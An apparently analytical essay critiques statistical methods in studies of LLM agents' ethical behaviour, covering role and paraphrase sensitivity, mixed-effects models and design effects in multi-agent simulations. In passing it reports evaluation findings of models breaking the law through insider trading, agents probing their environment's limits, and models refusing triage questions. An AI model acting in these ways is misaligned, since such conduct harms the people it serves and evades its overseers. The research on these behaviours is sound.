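The partner's behavior affected cooperation at least as much as the agent's assigned role did. Switching to a partner that opened with cooperation and then copied the agent's moves multiplied the odds of cooperating by six for the altruists and by 3.65 for the control group.

The stances differed much more in the dictator game. For the same version of GPT-3.5, the altruistic agents' odds of giving a larger amount were about 15 times the control group's (2.73 in log-odds), and the selfish agents' odds were about a twelfth of the control's (−2.53). The altruistic and cooperative agents did not differ significantly.

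### What the missing role term changes

Both of Phelps and Russell's statistical models include a random intercept for each participant but none for the role description. They therefore treat the 90 participants with a given stance as independent, although each description was given to 30 of them.

How much this matters depends on how much the descriptions differ, which the published estimates don't show. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the variance between participants was 0.975 on the log-odds scale, and the standard error of the difference between the selfish and control groups was about 0.17. If a fifth of the variance between participants came from the role descriptions, the true standard error would be about 0.40. The difference would then be less than two standard errors from zero, compared with more than four in the published analysis.

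The contrast between altruism and selfishness in the dictator game is much safer, at 5.3 in log-odds with a standard error of 0.30. Even if all the variance between participants came from the role descriptions, the difference would still be roughly four standard errors from zero. With fifteen descriptions in five groups, about 2.2 is enough for significance. So it is reasonable to conclude that altruistic roles of this kind made GPT-3.5 give away more than selfish ones did, not just that a philanthropist gave more than a shrewd businessperson.

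Phelps and Russell expected competitive agents to cooperate more than selfish ones in the prisoner's dilemma, but the selfish agents cooperated more in all three versions of GPT-3.5. The competitive roles included a "ruthless" trader and an athlete who wants to win "at any cost", while one of the selfish roles was a strategist who carefully navigates each situation. A careful strategist might cooperate for a few rounds out of self-interest, so the seven-point gap in the table could easily come from the choice of characters.

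Anyone can check this, because Phelps and Russell published their data with a record of the role description in each game. The reanalysis would keep the original formula and add one term:

```
... + (1 | role_text) + (1 | Participant_id)
```

With three descriptions per stance, the estimated variance between them would still be rough.

### TRIAGE and its random factor

Triage means sorting injured people by urgency when there aren't enough staff to treat everyone at once. Kirch and colleagues took 87 patient descriptions from training materials for medical staff and asked six language models to put each patient into one of four categories: minor, delayed, immediate or expectant (unlikely to survive). The correct answers came from the same materials. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are all outdated now.

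Kirch and colleagues gave some prompts no ethical instruction and others a deontological or a utilitarian one. They used only one text for each theory. GPT-4 wrote both texts by adapting a template from an earlier benchmark. Each is more than a hundred words long and combines several ideas. The utilitarian text, for example, asks the model to maximise overall happiness, but also to show kindness and practise generosity.

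They did vary the explanation of the four categories, which came in a neutral, an action-oriented and an outcome-oriented version. Their statistical model was:

```
correct_answer ~ model * prompt_type + (1 + model | question_id) + (1 | syntax)
```

Here `prompt_type` is the ethical instruction and `syntax` is the explanation of the categories, so the random factor for wording is attached to the task. The statistical model cannot separate the effect of utilitarianism from the effect of GPT-4's one utilitarian text, because the two always occur together.

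The formula also has no random slope, written `(1 + prompt_type | syntax)`, which would show whether the effect of an instruction varies between descriptions. Three descriptions would be too few to estimate one, though.

Kirch and colleagues chose the three descriptions to be different rather than sampling them at random. The descriptions also differ in content. The neutral version states that "immediate" patients need medical attention within 60 minutes to survive, and mentions airway, breathing and circulation. The action-oriented version gives only the instruction "Assist or obtain resources to assist." The neutral version produced the most correct answers, which is unsurprising because it provides the criteria for sorting patients, while the other versions mostly describe what happens to patients after the sorting.

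### Two papers and three sets of estimates

Sam and Vavekanand (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models*, report results from the same benchmark and also present it as their own work, together with another benchmark based on medical law. It is unclear which paper is the original report. Kirch and colleagues link to their code, which makes their version easier to check.

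The table gives the estimates for GPT-3.5, in log-odds of a correct answer compared with no ethical instruction, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Kirch and colleagues | Sam and Vavekanand, three descriptions | Sam and Vavekanand, neutral description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models in the analysis | Mixtral | GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku | Five others |
| Deontology | −0.948 (−1.422 to −0.474) | −0.948 (−1.446 to −0.450) | −0.616 (−1.372 to 0.139) |
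| Utilitarianism | −1.038 (−1.513 to −0.562) | −1.038 (−1.538 to −0.538) | −0.616 (−1.372 to 0.139) |
| Variance between descriptions | 0.069 | 0.020 | None to estimate |

Kirch and colleagues report −0.737 for utilitarianism in their main text, but that number belongs to a different comparison in their appendix, so the correct value is probably −1.038. The exact match between the two papers is surprising because the analyses include different models and estimate different amounts of variation between questions.

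Taken at face value, the effects are large. Kirch and colleagues' estimates imply that GPT-3.5 answers a question of average difficulty correctly about 45% of the time without an ethical instruction, 24% with the deontological one and 23% with the utilitarian one. The last two figures are close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

The variance of 0.02 between descriptions is small, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points for a question that the model gets right half the time. But this estimate is based on only three descriptions. Even without any other noise, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation would run from about 0.07 to 0.88 in log-odds, and the upper end is nearly as large as the effects of the ethical instructions. When Sam and Vavekanand treated the descriptions as fixed, which suits the design better, the descriptions had a significant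 effect on accuracy and the other estimates hardly changed.

With only the neutral description, neither ethical instruction had a significant effect (p = 0.11 for both). The smaller sample may explain this. Using one description leaves 87 answers per instruction instead of 261, which raises the standard error from about 0.25 to 0.39. The resulting interval includes zero, but it also includes −0.95 and −1.04. If the true effect were −0.95, a test with that standard error would miss it about three times in ten. The result therefore doesn't establish that the replication failed or that the effect depends on how the experimenter describes the task.

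The smaller estimate isn't strong evidence of a smaller effect either. The size of a coefficient in a logistic mixed-effects model depends partly on how much the questions vary, and the estimated variance between questions was 4.0 in this analysis and 6.2 in the larger one. The same change in the percentage of correct answers therefore gives a smaller coefficient here. The answers also seem to be a subset of those in the larger analysis, so this is not an independent replication. The instructions may do less harm when the model has the criteria for sorting patients, but showing that would require testing directly whether the instructions' effect differs between descriptions.

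### Did the ethical theories matter at all?

There are good reasons to doubt that utilitarianism or deontology lowered GPT-3.5's score. Triage already puts the greater good ahead of individual needs, so a utilitarian instruction should raise the score if it has any effect. Yet the utilitarian and deontological texts had almost the same effect, differing by only 0.09 in log-odds.

Sam and Vavekanand traced the harm to answers that didn't follow instructions, because the model either refused or used the wrong format. If so, the texts mostly interfered with answering and didn't change the model's judgment about patients. The ethical text came between the patient's description and the format instructions, where a hundred words on moral duty could well have distracted the model. The Decoder reports that a much newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also refused more often after any kind of moral prompt.

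Two other prompts in the experiment, which told the model to put money before patients, offer a rough comparison. One cast it as a profit-driven doctor's assistant and the other as a cost-cutting healthcare assistant. For GPT-3.5, the first lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.72 and the second by 0.35, which was not significant. GPT-3.5 therefore did no better after an appeal to moral duty than after an instruction to put money first, which is consistent with the idea that any long, distracting text would have lowered its accuracy. For GPT-4, the profit-driven prompt lowered the log-odds by 1.99 and the ethical prompts by only 0.72 and 0.90, so the content of a prompt evidently mattered for some models.

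A better version of the experiment would take little work. GPT-4 wrote the two ethical instructions from a template, so a language model could write twenty versions of each in the same way, and the experimenter could then remove the extra appeals to kindness and generosity. The experimenter would also add equally long texts with no ethical content as controls, use every text with all 87 patients, and include a random intercept for wording, `(1 | wording)`, in the formula.

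## Whether findings hold when the words or the model change

Twenty versions of each TRIAGE instruction would show whether GPT-3.5's drop in accuracy depends on two particular texts. Running the original texts again, or trying them on a newer model, would answer different questions. Researchers call all of these replications, so a reader who hears that a result "replicated" still has to ask what changed:

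- Same words, new runs: the experimenter repeats the experiment exactly. If the result comes back, it probably wasn't a chance difference between runs.
- New words, same model: the experimenter rewrites a text without changing its meaning. If the result comes back, it doesn't depend on one wording.
- Same words, new model: the experimenter gives the original texts to another model. If the result comes back, it doesn't depend on one model.

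Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a finding will pass the others. In the invented experiment with promises, another 100 games using the first sentence for each value would again make the utilitarian agent look more cooperative, but using the second pair of sentences would again reverse the result.

If an experiment expresses each value in only one text, a finding's failure to hold in a new model is ambiguous. The new model may not respond to the value, or it may respond to the value but not to that wording. The reproduction of GovSim had this limitation because it reused one universalization sentence.

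### Fukui's instructions in four models

*How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (Fukui, 2026) tests whether the form of an ethical instruction matters. Ten agents talk for 16 turns while a scripted facilitator moves from harmless topics to sexual pressure, shaming and threats of exclusion. The agents can speak publicly, whisper to one another or write a private monologue. Their system prompt contains no ethical instruction, a short list of rules, similar norms with reasons, or a description of the agent as a thoughtful person who trusts its own ethical judgment. Each format has one text, in matching Japanese and English versions.

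The main outcome is a "dissociation index", meant to capture the gap between what agents think privately and how they behave in public. It adds the standardised scores for private monologue and protective language, then subtracts the standardised score for sexual language.

With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in Japanese, the rules raised the index by 0.80 standard deviations compared with no instruction. The version with reasons scored 0.68 lower than the rules, and the description of a thoughtful person scored 0.63 higher than no instruction. GPT-4o mini, Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not show this pattern.

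According to the methods section, Fukui's Llama simulations are existing data from an earlier study, though Fukui reports that the Japanese results "fully replicated" that study's. The three hypotheses came from the same Japanese results, so testing them on this data adds no evidence that the pattern would appear again in new runs. Of the more than 600 simulations, 360 were new, and none of those used Llama.

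In an appendix, Fukui reports rerunning the description of a thoughtful person with Llama, in the same words, months after the first runs. The index differed between the two sets of runs by 0.17 standard deviations in Japanese and 0.23 in English, and neither difference was significant. With about 25 simulations in each group, though, the true difference could easily be half a standard deviation. The repeat also had no new control group, so it tested whether the index had drifted but not whether the instruction still had an effect.

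Three other models received the same wording. Their results are evidence against a universal pattern, but weaker evidence that the pattern is specific to Llama. With 15 simulations per condition, the standard error of each comparison is about 0.37. In GPT-4o mini, the rules raised the Japanese index by 0.24, which is only about 1.2 standard errors from Llama's 0.80. The contrast is somewhat stronger for the average of the three models, which differs from Llama's result by 1.7 to 2.2 standard errors on the three hypotheses. However, Llama's figures are probably too high, because the hypotheses came from those same figures.

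The paper's Bayes factors are not much help here. All 24 in the main table are above 1, which favours an effect. One of them is 1.4 for a comparison with an observed difference of 0.00, where a standard Bayes factor would favour no effect.

Llama didn't show the pattern in English either, with differences of 0.15, −0.26 and 0.00. Comparing the two languages changes the wording while keeping the model the same, but the translation changed the entire simulation, so the ethical instruction may not be responsible for any difference in results.

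One result in Sonnet 4.5 held under the same change of language. In both Japanese and English, the model's index was highest with the instruction that included reasons and lowest with the description of a thoughtful person. The gap between the two is about two standard errors in each language. Fukui found this pattern by exploring the data, so it needs a new test, but it is more promising than the Llama pattern.

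Only one comparison comes close to rewording an ethical instruction. Fukui gave Llama a longer set of rules to check whether the number of words mattered. In Japanese, the index was 0.42 standard deviations lower with the longer rules than with the short ones. This difference is about half the size of the short rules' effect, but it could be due to chance. The longer rules probably add content too, so they aren't a clean paraphrase.

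Two problems with the texts would remain even if another model gave the same result. First, the short rules include "Do not reference sexual content", and the index rises when agents use less sexual language, so an agent that simply obeyed this rule would score as more dissociated. Second, the version with reasons differs from the rules in more than its reasons, since it ends with a statement to the agents that its contents "are not rules".

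### Three paraphrases in MoralSim

Backmann and colleagues tested whether their agents' behaviour in social dilemmas depended on the wording of the prompt. For each of two situations, GPT-4o wrote three paraphrases of the whole system prompt, which stated no ethical objective. In one situation, business partners have a contract to report their earnings honestly and share them. In the other, two technology companies decide whether to violate their users' privacy. The researchers ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 with five random seeds per prompt.

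In tests by Backmann and colleagues, paraphrasing the prompt changed the share of moral choices by an average of 1.8 percentage points and the payoff by 2.1. They concluded that behaviour was highly consistent under paraphrasing in the settings they tested.

Most of those settings left little room for change. With the original prompts, both models reported their earnings honestly 100% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 protected privacy in 1.7% of its choices. GPT-4o protected privacy in 75% of its choices, the only rate that could move far in either direction.

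If the published average and standard deviation describe the twelve comparisons between a paraphrase and its original, GPT-4o's average shift in the privacy game was at most about 6 points, even if nothing else changed. With five seeds and as much variation between runs as the original prompt produced, chance alone would create an average shift of about 5 points. The test is therefore good evidence against very large wording effects in that game, but it can't rule out an effect of 10 points.

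Other situations would have been harder tests. When GPT-4o faced an opponent that always protected privacy, its average was 40% with a standard deviation of 54.8, which is what five seeds give if two runs score 100% and three score zero. A paraphrase might well change how often the agent ends up at each extreme, but measuring that would take far more than five seeds.

In the same research, all nine models cooperated more when a game was given a moral context than in its neutral version. The increase ranged from 8 points in Qwen3 to 48 in GPT-4o. Each average covers three different moral contexts, so the result doesn't depend on a single story.

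### A 99-point spread

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, found far greater sensitivity to wording. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in three workplace dilemmas:

- An agent that monitors pollution detects a leak. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but waiting could allow a harmful spill.
- A technical-support agent can recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer.
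- An agent at a financial company can answer a customer's question about data directly, or send a link to the privacy policy as its instructions prefer.

Libert and colleagues tested whether the same model's choices hold when a dilemma is reworded. Each dilemma ends in a choice between two options that they consider defensible. They wrote five versions of every scenario, meant to keep all the numbers and morally relevant facts the same. They also varied the stakes, such as the price of an upgrade, over five levels, and ran each combination 100 times at temperature 0.7. They reworded only the scenario and did not test different wordings of an ethical objective.

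The largest gap between any two paraphrases at the same level of stakes was 99 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 97 for GPT-5.4, which means each agent almost never took the action under one paraphrase and almost always took it under another. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one dilemma, and the largest gap for the ninth, Mistral Large, was 46.

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. If wording had no effect and every rate were near 50%, the largest gap across the three dilemmas and five levels would typically be about 20 points.

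The gaps measure sensitivity to wording only if the paraphrases are equivalent, which is hard to guarantee when someone rewrites a whole scenario. If one version hints more strongly that the customer is confused, for example, the agent could have a good reason to decide differently. The paper describes no check of equivalence by independent judges.

### The stability score

The largest gap is a poor measure of how much wording usually matters, and Libert and colleagues also calculate a stability score. At each level of stakes, they take the variance between the five paraphrases and subtract the part that run noise would produce, as in the earlier calculation of wording variance. They average the result over the five levels, divide it by 0.30 (the largest variance that five rates between 0 and 1 can have), take the square root and subtract it from 1:

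**S = 1 − √(average wording variance / 0.30)**

A score of 1 means that no variation between paraphrases remains after the correction. A score of 0 means that the paraphrases split as evenly as possible between those that never lead to the action and those that always do. If the five paraphrases lead to the action in 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80% of runs at every level, the score is about 0.58. If the rates are 44, 47, 50, 53 and 56%, the score is 1.

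Averaging over the levels reduces the effect of a single extreme result. Suppose four paraphrases give 0% and one gives 99% at one level, while all five agree at the other four levels. The score is about 0.64, despite the 99-point gap.

Multiplying 1 − S by about 55 points converts the score back into the standard deviation between wordings. Llama 3.3 scored 0.59 in the financial dilemma, which gives a standard deviation of about 22 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76 in the upgrade dilemma, which gives about 13 points. These are still large effects, but much smaller than the largest gaps for the same models, 73 and 77 points.

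Another of their measures, decisiveness, is low when an agent takes each option about half the time. Six of the nine models scored below 0.20 in the financial dilemma. Libert and colleagues infer from this that the same prompt produced opposite choices about half the time, but they calculate decisiveness after averaging over the paraphrases. If three paraphrases always led to one choice and two always led to the other, the score would be close to zero even though no prompt produced both choices.

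A rough calculation from the published scores suggests that wording accounts for nearly a quarter of the variance in Llama's choices in the financial dilemma, and differences between runs of the same prompt account for the rest. Its choices there were therefore mostly random, though wording had a substantial effect.

### Models that always refuse

Libert and colleagues show in an appendix how a model can appear perfectly stable. They used a published scenario in which an AI trading agent can save its company through illegal insider trading. They changed names, formatting, tool names, sentence structure, or all of these at once, and ran each version 300 times with each of seven models.

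Llama 3.3 broke the law in 0% to 88.7% of runs, depending on the version. The gap between the lowest and highest rates was about 71 percentage points for both Mistral Small and DeepSeek V3.1, and 49 for Qwen3. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never broke the law in 27,000 runs.

Libert and colleagues give two possible explanations. These models may firmly reject insider trading however it is described, or they may have learned in training to recognise this well-known scenario. The results can't distinguish between the two because every version kept the structure of the original. This is one reason they wrote new dilemmas.

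The same appendix reports six repeats of 300 runs each, all with the same wording, whose results differed by 3 to 10 percentage points. At a rate near 50%, chance alone would produce a gap of about 7 points between the highest and lowest of six such repeats, so the results were about as consistent as could be expected. They might not have held at a different temperature. With identical wording, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6.

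### Rewording "Do what you want."

The experiments above reworded long scenarios. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, reworded a one-sentence instruction, which is closer to rewording an ethical objective. Their agents work in a folder of files from a public service, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing tables. The system prompt gives them almost no direction, with versions such as "Do what you want." and "You have no assigned task."

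The main experiment gave ten models the same prompts. The share of open-ended runs in which the agent wrote a file or chose a task for itself ranged from 0% to 90% across the models.

For the paraphrase test, Kozachek and Srivastava wrote two new versions of each of these two sentences. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B ten times each with every new version in each of four public services, for 320 runs. The kind of outcome stayed the same, but the rates changed. Whenever Llama wrote files, they were boilerplate with no real content and never contradicted the records. Qwen wrote no boilerplate, and what it wrote agreed with the records. The share of runs in which Llama produced anything, however, ranged from 30% to 100%.

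The outcomes are stable partly because of how they are defined, since a category that covers few runs can hardly change. In most of Llama's 16 combinations of sentence and service, more than half of the runs ended without any file, so "boilerplate" describes the files and not the typical run. Qwen wrote no files in 11 of its 16 combinations.

Llama's original rate in the city budget scenario is not a safe baseline for judging the effect of rewording. With "Do what you want.", Llama originally produced something in 53% of 15 runs, compared with 100% and 80% for the two rewordings. When Kozachek and Srivastava reran the original sentence with the same 15 seeds, the rate was 100%. A jump that large would be unusual by chance for a single model, though this was the largest of ten. The company serving the model may also have changed something.

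Comparing the rewordings with each other avoids this problem. These are Llama's rates for the two versions of "You have no assigned task."

| Wording | City budget | Hospital | College | Waterways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No task has been assigned to you." | 50% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| "There is currently no task for you to complete." | 90% | 70% | 70% | 90% |

Across the four services, Llama produced something in 17 of 40 runs with the first sentence and 32 of 40 with the second. The difference is about 38 percentage points, with a standard error of 10, and it is in the same direction in each service. This is good evidence that rewording one short instruction can change what a small model does.

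One of the main findings is that agents tested the limits of their environment 60% less often when they had real records to work with than in a nearly empty folder (p < 10⁻¹⁴). But in the empty folder, rewording the prompt reduced one model's rate from about three attempts per run to almost none. Kozachek and Srivastava therefore restrict the 60% figure to the exact prompts they used.

### Ten descriptions of the dictator game

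*Benevolent Dictators?* used more wordings than any of these experiments. The researchers wrote ten neutral descriptions of the dictator game by hand and ran each ten times with eight models. This part of the study can show how paraphrasing affects the results, unlike its comparison of system prompts.

DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an even split throughout. Gemini, Grok and, to some extent, Mixtral were much less consistent. Gemini gave away far more when the prompt said "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin".

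The paper pools all 100 answers for each model and condition, so its plots don't show how much of the variation comes from the ten descriptions and how much from repeated runs. Each description has ten runs, so a mixed-effects model with a random intercept for the description could separate the two. This would show how much the answers of eight AI models vary with wording in a game that researchers often use to test prosocial instructions.

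The text is also inconsistent about Llama. It lists Llama among the models that the longer system prompts made more generous, then gives it as an example of a model that did not change significantly, so the text is not a reliable source on that model.

### Why some shifts are small and others huge

The studies reworded different texts and summarised the results in different ways:

| Study | Text reworded | Wordings | Models | Result |
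|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backmann and colleagues | Whole system prompt | Original and 3 paraphrases | 2 | Average shift of about 2 points |
| Libert and colleagues, dilemmas | Whole scenario | 5 | 9 | Largest gap of 46 to 99 points |
| Kozachek and Srivastava | One-sentence instruction | 2 new versions of each of 2 sentences | 2 | Llama's rates from 30% to 100% |
| *Benevolent Dictators?* | Description of the game | 10 | 8 | Not separated from run noise |

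Part of the difference between 2 points and 99 comes from comparing an average with a maximum. Suppose the true standard deviation between wordings is 10 points and there is no run noise. Two randomly chosen wordings will differ by about 11 points on average, and the highest and lowest of five will differ by about 23. If an experimenter tests five wordings in each of 15 combinations of dilemma and stakes, the largest gap will be about 40 points, almost four times the average difference between two wordings, even though the sensitivity to wording is the same.

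Floor and ceiling effects matter at least as much. A wording that greatly changes a rate near 50% may hardly change one near 0% or 100%, as the log-odds scale implies. Backmann and colleagues mostly tested models that already made the same choice nearly every time. Libert and colleagues wrote dilemmas with two defensible options, where a small push is more likely to change the decision. Even so, a gap of 99 points requires a shift of more than 10 in log-odds, so some of their paraphrases must have had very strong effects.

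If one wording in ten reverses an agent's behaviour, a set of three paraphrases will miss it 73% of the time, and a set of five 59%. The source of the paraphrases may matter too. GPT-4o wrote all the paraphrases in MoralSim, and its three versions of each prompt follow the original closely.

The tasks also differ. MoralSim's score is an average over the rounds of a repeated game in which the agent sees its opponent's earlier moves. After a few rounds, this history may outweigh the prompt's wording. In the three workplace dilemmas, the agents make only one decision, so later events can't offset the wording's influence.

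Finally, stability differs between models and can vary between tasks for the same model. Llama 3.3 had a nearly perfect overall score in the chemical spill, which requires a stability score close to 1, but its stability score in the financial dilemma was only 0.59. None of these experiments can therefore support a general claim that language models are, or are not, robust to paraphrasing.

### A stable policy or none

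Libert and colleagues offer two explanations for the instability and acknowledge that their results fit both. The model may have a stable policy, meaning a consistent way of turning situations into choices, but the wording obscures it. In that case, the errors could come from conflicting objectives, training that doesn't carry over well to new situations, or weak moral reasoning. Alternatively, the model may have no policy independent of the wording. Because it works by predicting the next word, the form of the prompt may be part of what determines the choice.

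A mixed-effects model can estimate how often a utilitarian agent cooperates across a population of wordings. Adding more paraphrases won't show whether the agent has a stable policy, because the average exists either way. If there is a stable policy, the estimate gives us some information about it. Otherwise, the estimate is still a correct summary of the agent's behavior across those wordings, which a developer could use, but it isn't evidence of a hidden utilitarian disposition.

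One useful test would raise the stakes under each paraphrase and compare how the agent's recommendations change. Suppose an agent recommends the upgrade below some price and refuses above it. If paraphrasing only introduces error, one paraphrase might raise that limit slightly and another might lower it slightly. At a price between the two limits, the agent would almost always recommend the upgrade under one paraphrase and almost never under the other, so a small difference in the limit would explain the 99-point gap. If the agent had no policy, we would expect the patterns to differ, with recommendations falling as the price rises under one paraphrase and rising under another.

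The five-by-five design makes this comparison possible. In the published results, averaged over paraphrases, most models responded to higher stakes in a consistent direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, recommended the cheapest upgrade 96% of the time and the most expensive one 2% of the time. This suggests some underlying structure, but averages can hide paraphrases that produced different responses.

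Another test would use new dilemmas. If an agent has a stable policy on honesty towards customers, its average behaviour in several dilemmas about it should predict its behaviour in others. The three existing dilemmas concern different moral conflicts, so uneven performance across them is only weak evidence that a model lacks a stable policy.

Training could also provide evidence about whether a model has a policy. According to Libert and colleagues, training a model to give the same answer to different paraphrases could help if it has a policy, but training on outputs would be insufficient in principle if it has none. Researchers could train on some paraphrases and test on unseen dilemmas and writing styles. Success would be hard to interpret, though, because the training might have created the policy. Studying the model's internal calculations before this training would avoid the problem,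 if researchers could find a representation of the choice that stays the same across paraphrases.

Both explanations may be right in different situations. In the financial dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the customer a direct answer at nearly every opportunity, but elsewhere its choices varied widely with wording. Asking whether a model has a stable policy on a particular question is more useful than asking whether it has one at all. The claim by Libert and colleagues that agents aren't currently "the kind of object to which alignment can meaningfully apply" is too strong for evidence from three dilemmas, all chosen because either option was defensible.

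### From scenarios to ethical objectives

None of these experiments sampled paraphrases of an ethical objective, and their numbers don't apply directly to the wording of one. A scenario's wording affects a comparison between values differently than an objective's wording does. In a typical experiment, utilitarian and deontological agents read the same scenario, so its wording, like a shared sentence frame, distorts the comparison only if it affects one group more than the other.

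The wording of the objective offers no such protection, because each value has its own text. Suppose paraphrases of an objective varied as much as Llama's paraphrases of the financial dilemma, with a standard deviation of 22 points. With one sentence per value, the standard error of the value effect would be at least 31 points, however many runs the experiment included. Variation in the objective's wording could therefore distort the estimated value effect more than the 99-point spread does, even if that variation were much smaller.

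It is unknown whether objectives vary that much. They may vary less, because they are usually much shorter than scenarios, and in the insider trading tests, changing more of the text tended to have a larger effect. But Llama's behaviour differed by 38 points between the two sentences about having no task, which were also short.

The instruction in that case left the agent free to do almost anything, while an ethical objective may largely determine the choice. GPT-5.4's results in the financial dilemma suggest that this makes choices more stable. Its choices were unstable when both options were defensible, but when Libert and colleagues added information that made one option clearly right, it chose that option almost every time across all five paraphrases. Other models, including Mistral Large and Llama 3.3, often chose wrongly even then. So rewording an objective such as "Maximise the total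 payoff" may be fairly safe in a simple game with a capable model, but rewording "Care about other people" may change the results of a long negotiation.

A wording that works well in one model may work badly in another. Testing twenty paraphrases in one model and a single paraphrase in twenty models would not rule this out. To find out whether a value has similar effects across models, an experimenter has to give every model several wordings of each value and check whether the difference in cooperation between values, and not just the average level, stays the same.

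## What counts as one observation when agents interact

When ten agents talk for sixteen turns, as in Fukui's simulations, their 160 contributions are not independent observations, because each agent reads what the others write and continues from its own earlier turns. In the fishing game, for example, if one agent happens to propose a low catch in the first month and the others agree, that one chance event could lead all of them to fish moderately for the rest of the year.

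Pseudoreplication means counting dependent observations as independent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a simulated network that carries a million data packets in one run, which amounts to a million observations of a single unit. The recommended remedy is to find the level at which the experiment restarts with new random choices, and to summarise each unit at that level with one number. When agents interact, that unit is the whole simulation, and the number could be the agents' average score or how long the lake lasted.

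A researcher who runs a simulation only once can't tell how much the outcome would vary between runs, even if the simulation contains a million agents. According to *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), earlier studies of this kind often relied on a single run.

### The design effect

The design effect measures how much information a researcher loses because agents in the same simulation resemble one another:

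**design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ**

Here m is the number of agents per simulation, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in agents' scores that lies between simulations. Dividing the total number of agents by the design effect gives the number of independent agents that would provide the same information.

Suppose an experimenter runs 20 simulations of 10 agents each, with a correlation of 0.5 between agents in the same simulation. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so her 200 agents are equivalent to about 36 independent ones. If she put 100 agents in each simulation, her 2,000 agents would be equivalent to only about 40. Running 40 simulations of 10 agents would bring the number to about 73 with only 400 agents.

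The correlation between agents in the same simulation depends on the outcome. It is 1 for the number of months the lake lasts, because they all share the same lake. It can be negative for their individual catches, because fish that one agent takes are unavailable to the others. In trials that assign whole classes to a teaching method, most correlations are between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*.

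Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, estimated the correlation for agents that discuss how to divide a budget. Each run had eight copies of one model. The researchers measured how far each copy's answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire changed over 30 rounds. The estimated correlations ranged from −0.079 to 0.129, with design effects of up to 1.91.

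These estimates are rough because no condition had more than eight runs per scenario. With eight runs, the standard error of a correlation near 0.129 is about 0.12. In the main condition, the eight agents formed two groups that never talked to each other, so a correlation calculated over all eight may understate the correlation within each group.

Zheng and colleagues base their claim that interaction breaks independence mostly on a different result. The agents' answers changed about 0.18 points more per personality trait after discussion than without it. But a change in the average doesn't show that agents influenced one another. Agents that wrote a similar amount of text alone showed about three quarters of the same change. The better reason to treat each simulation as one observation is that the agents read one another's messages.

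### Simulations that share a wording

Simulations that use the same text also resemble one another, which adds a third level to the calculation. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a formula for pupils in classes within schools. For agents in simulations within wordings, it becomes:

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ + m(s − 1)ρ₂**

Here s is the number of simulations per wording, and ρ₂ is the share of the variance that comes from wording. The correlation between agents in the same simulation, ρ₁, includes the effects of their shared wording and history.

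Take the same 20 simulations of 10 agents, all for one value. If ρ₁ is 0.5 and ρ₂ is 0.2, the number of wordings makes a large difference:

| Wordings | Simulations per wording | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 5.5 | 36 |
| 5 | 4 | 11.5 | 17 |
| 1 | 20 | 43.5 | 4.6 |

With one wording, the equivalent number of independent agents can never exceed 5 (1 divided by 0.2), even after thousands of simulations. The experimenter can't discover this from her data, because a single wording can't show variation between wordings. She would estimate the correlation within simulations at 0.375 (0.3 out of the remaining 0.8) and conclude that her agents were equivalent to about 46 independent ones. This design would therefore appear to be the most informative of the three, although it is the least.

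### One wording for the whole group

The simplest way to sample wordings is to draw one for each simulation and give it to every agent. The experimenter then averages the agents' scores and fits the usual mixed-effects model to the simulation means:

```
simulation_mean ~ value + (1 | wording)
```

To estimate the wording variance, she has to use at least some wordings in more than one simulation.

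With this design, the researcher doesn't need to work out who influenced whom. If a wording makes one agent generous and the others imitate it, their imitation is part of that wording's effect on a group.

This effect can be much larger than the effect on a lone agent. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.2 to act strategically and maximise its own payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They presented this instruction as prose, a bulleted list or a table without changing its meaning.

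Against a program that always cooperated, an agent earned 3 points per round for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so its cooperation rate can be calculated from its average payoff. Agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with prose, the largest difference possible, and 1.46 more than agents with the list. Agents with prose therefore cooperated practically every time and agents with the list about 73% of the time, a gap of 27 percentage points.

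When two agents with the same format played each other, the gap grew to 76 points. Retaliation could explain the increase, since one early defection can lead to many more. Ye and colleagues ran each condition 30 times and counted each run as one observation. The gap was similar in Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 point in DeepSeek-V3.2.

### A different wording for each agent

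An experimenter could instead draw a separate wording for each agent. This looks like an efficient way to test many wordings, because each simulation of ten agents includes up to ten different wordings.

If the agents don't influence one another and each gets an independently drawn wording, the effects of the wordings partly cancel out in the group's average. Averaging over N agents divides the wording variance by N. For example, if the standard deviation between wordings is 10 points for agents acting alone, it is 10/√10, or about 3.2 points, for the average of ten agents.

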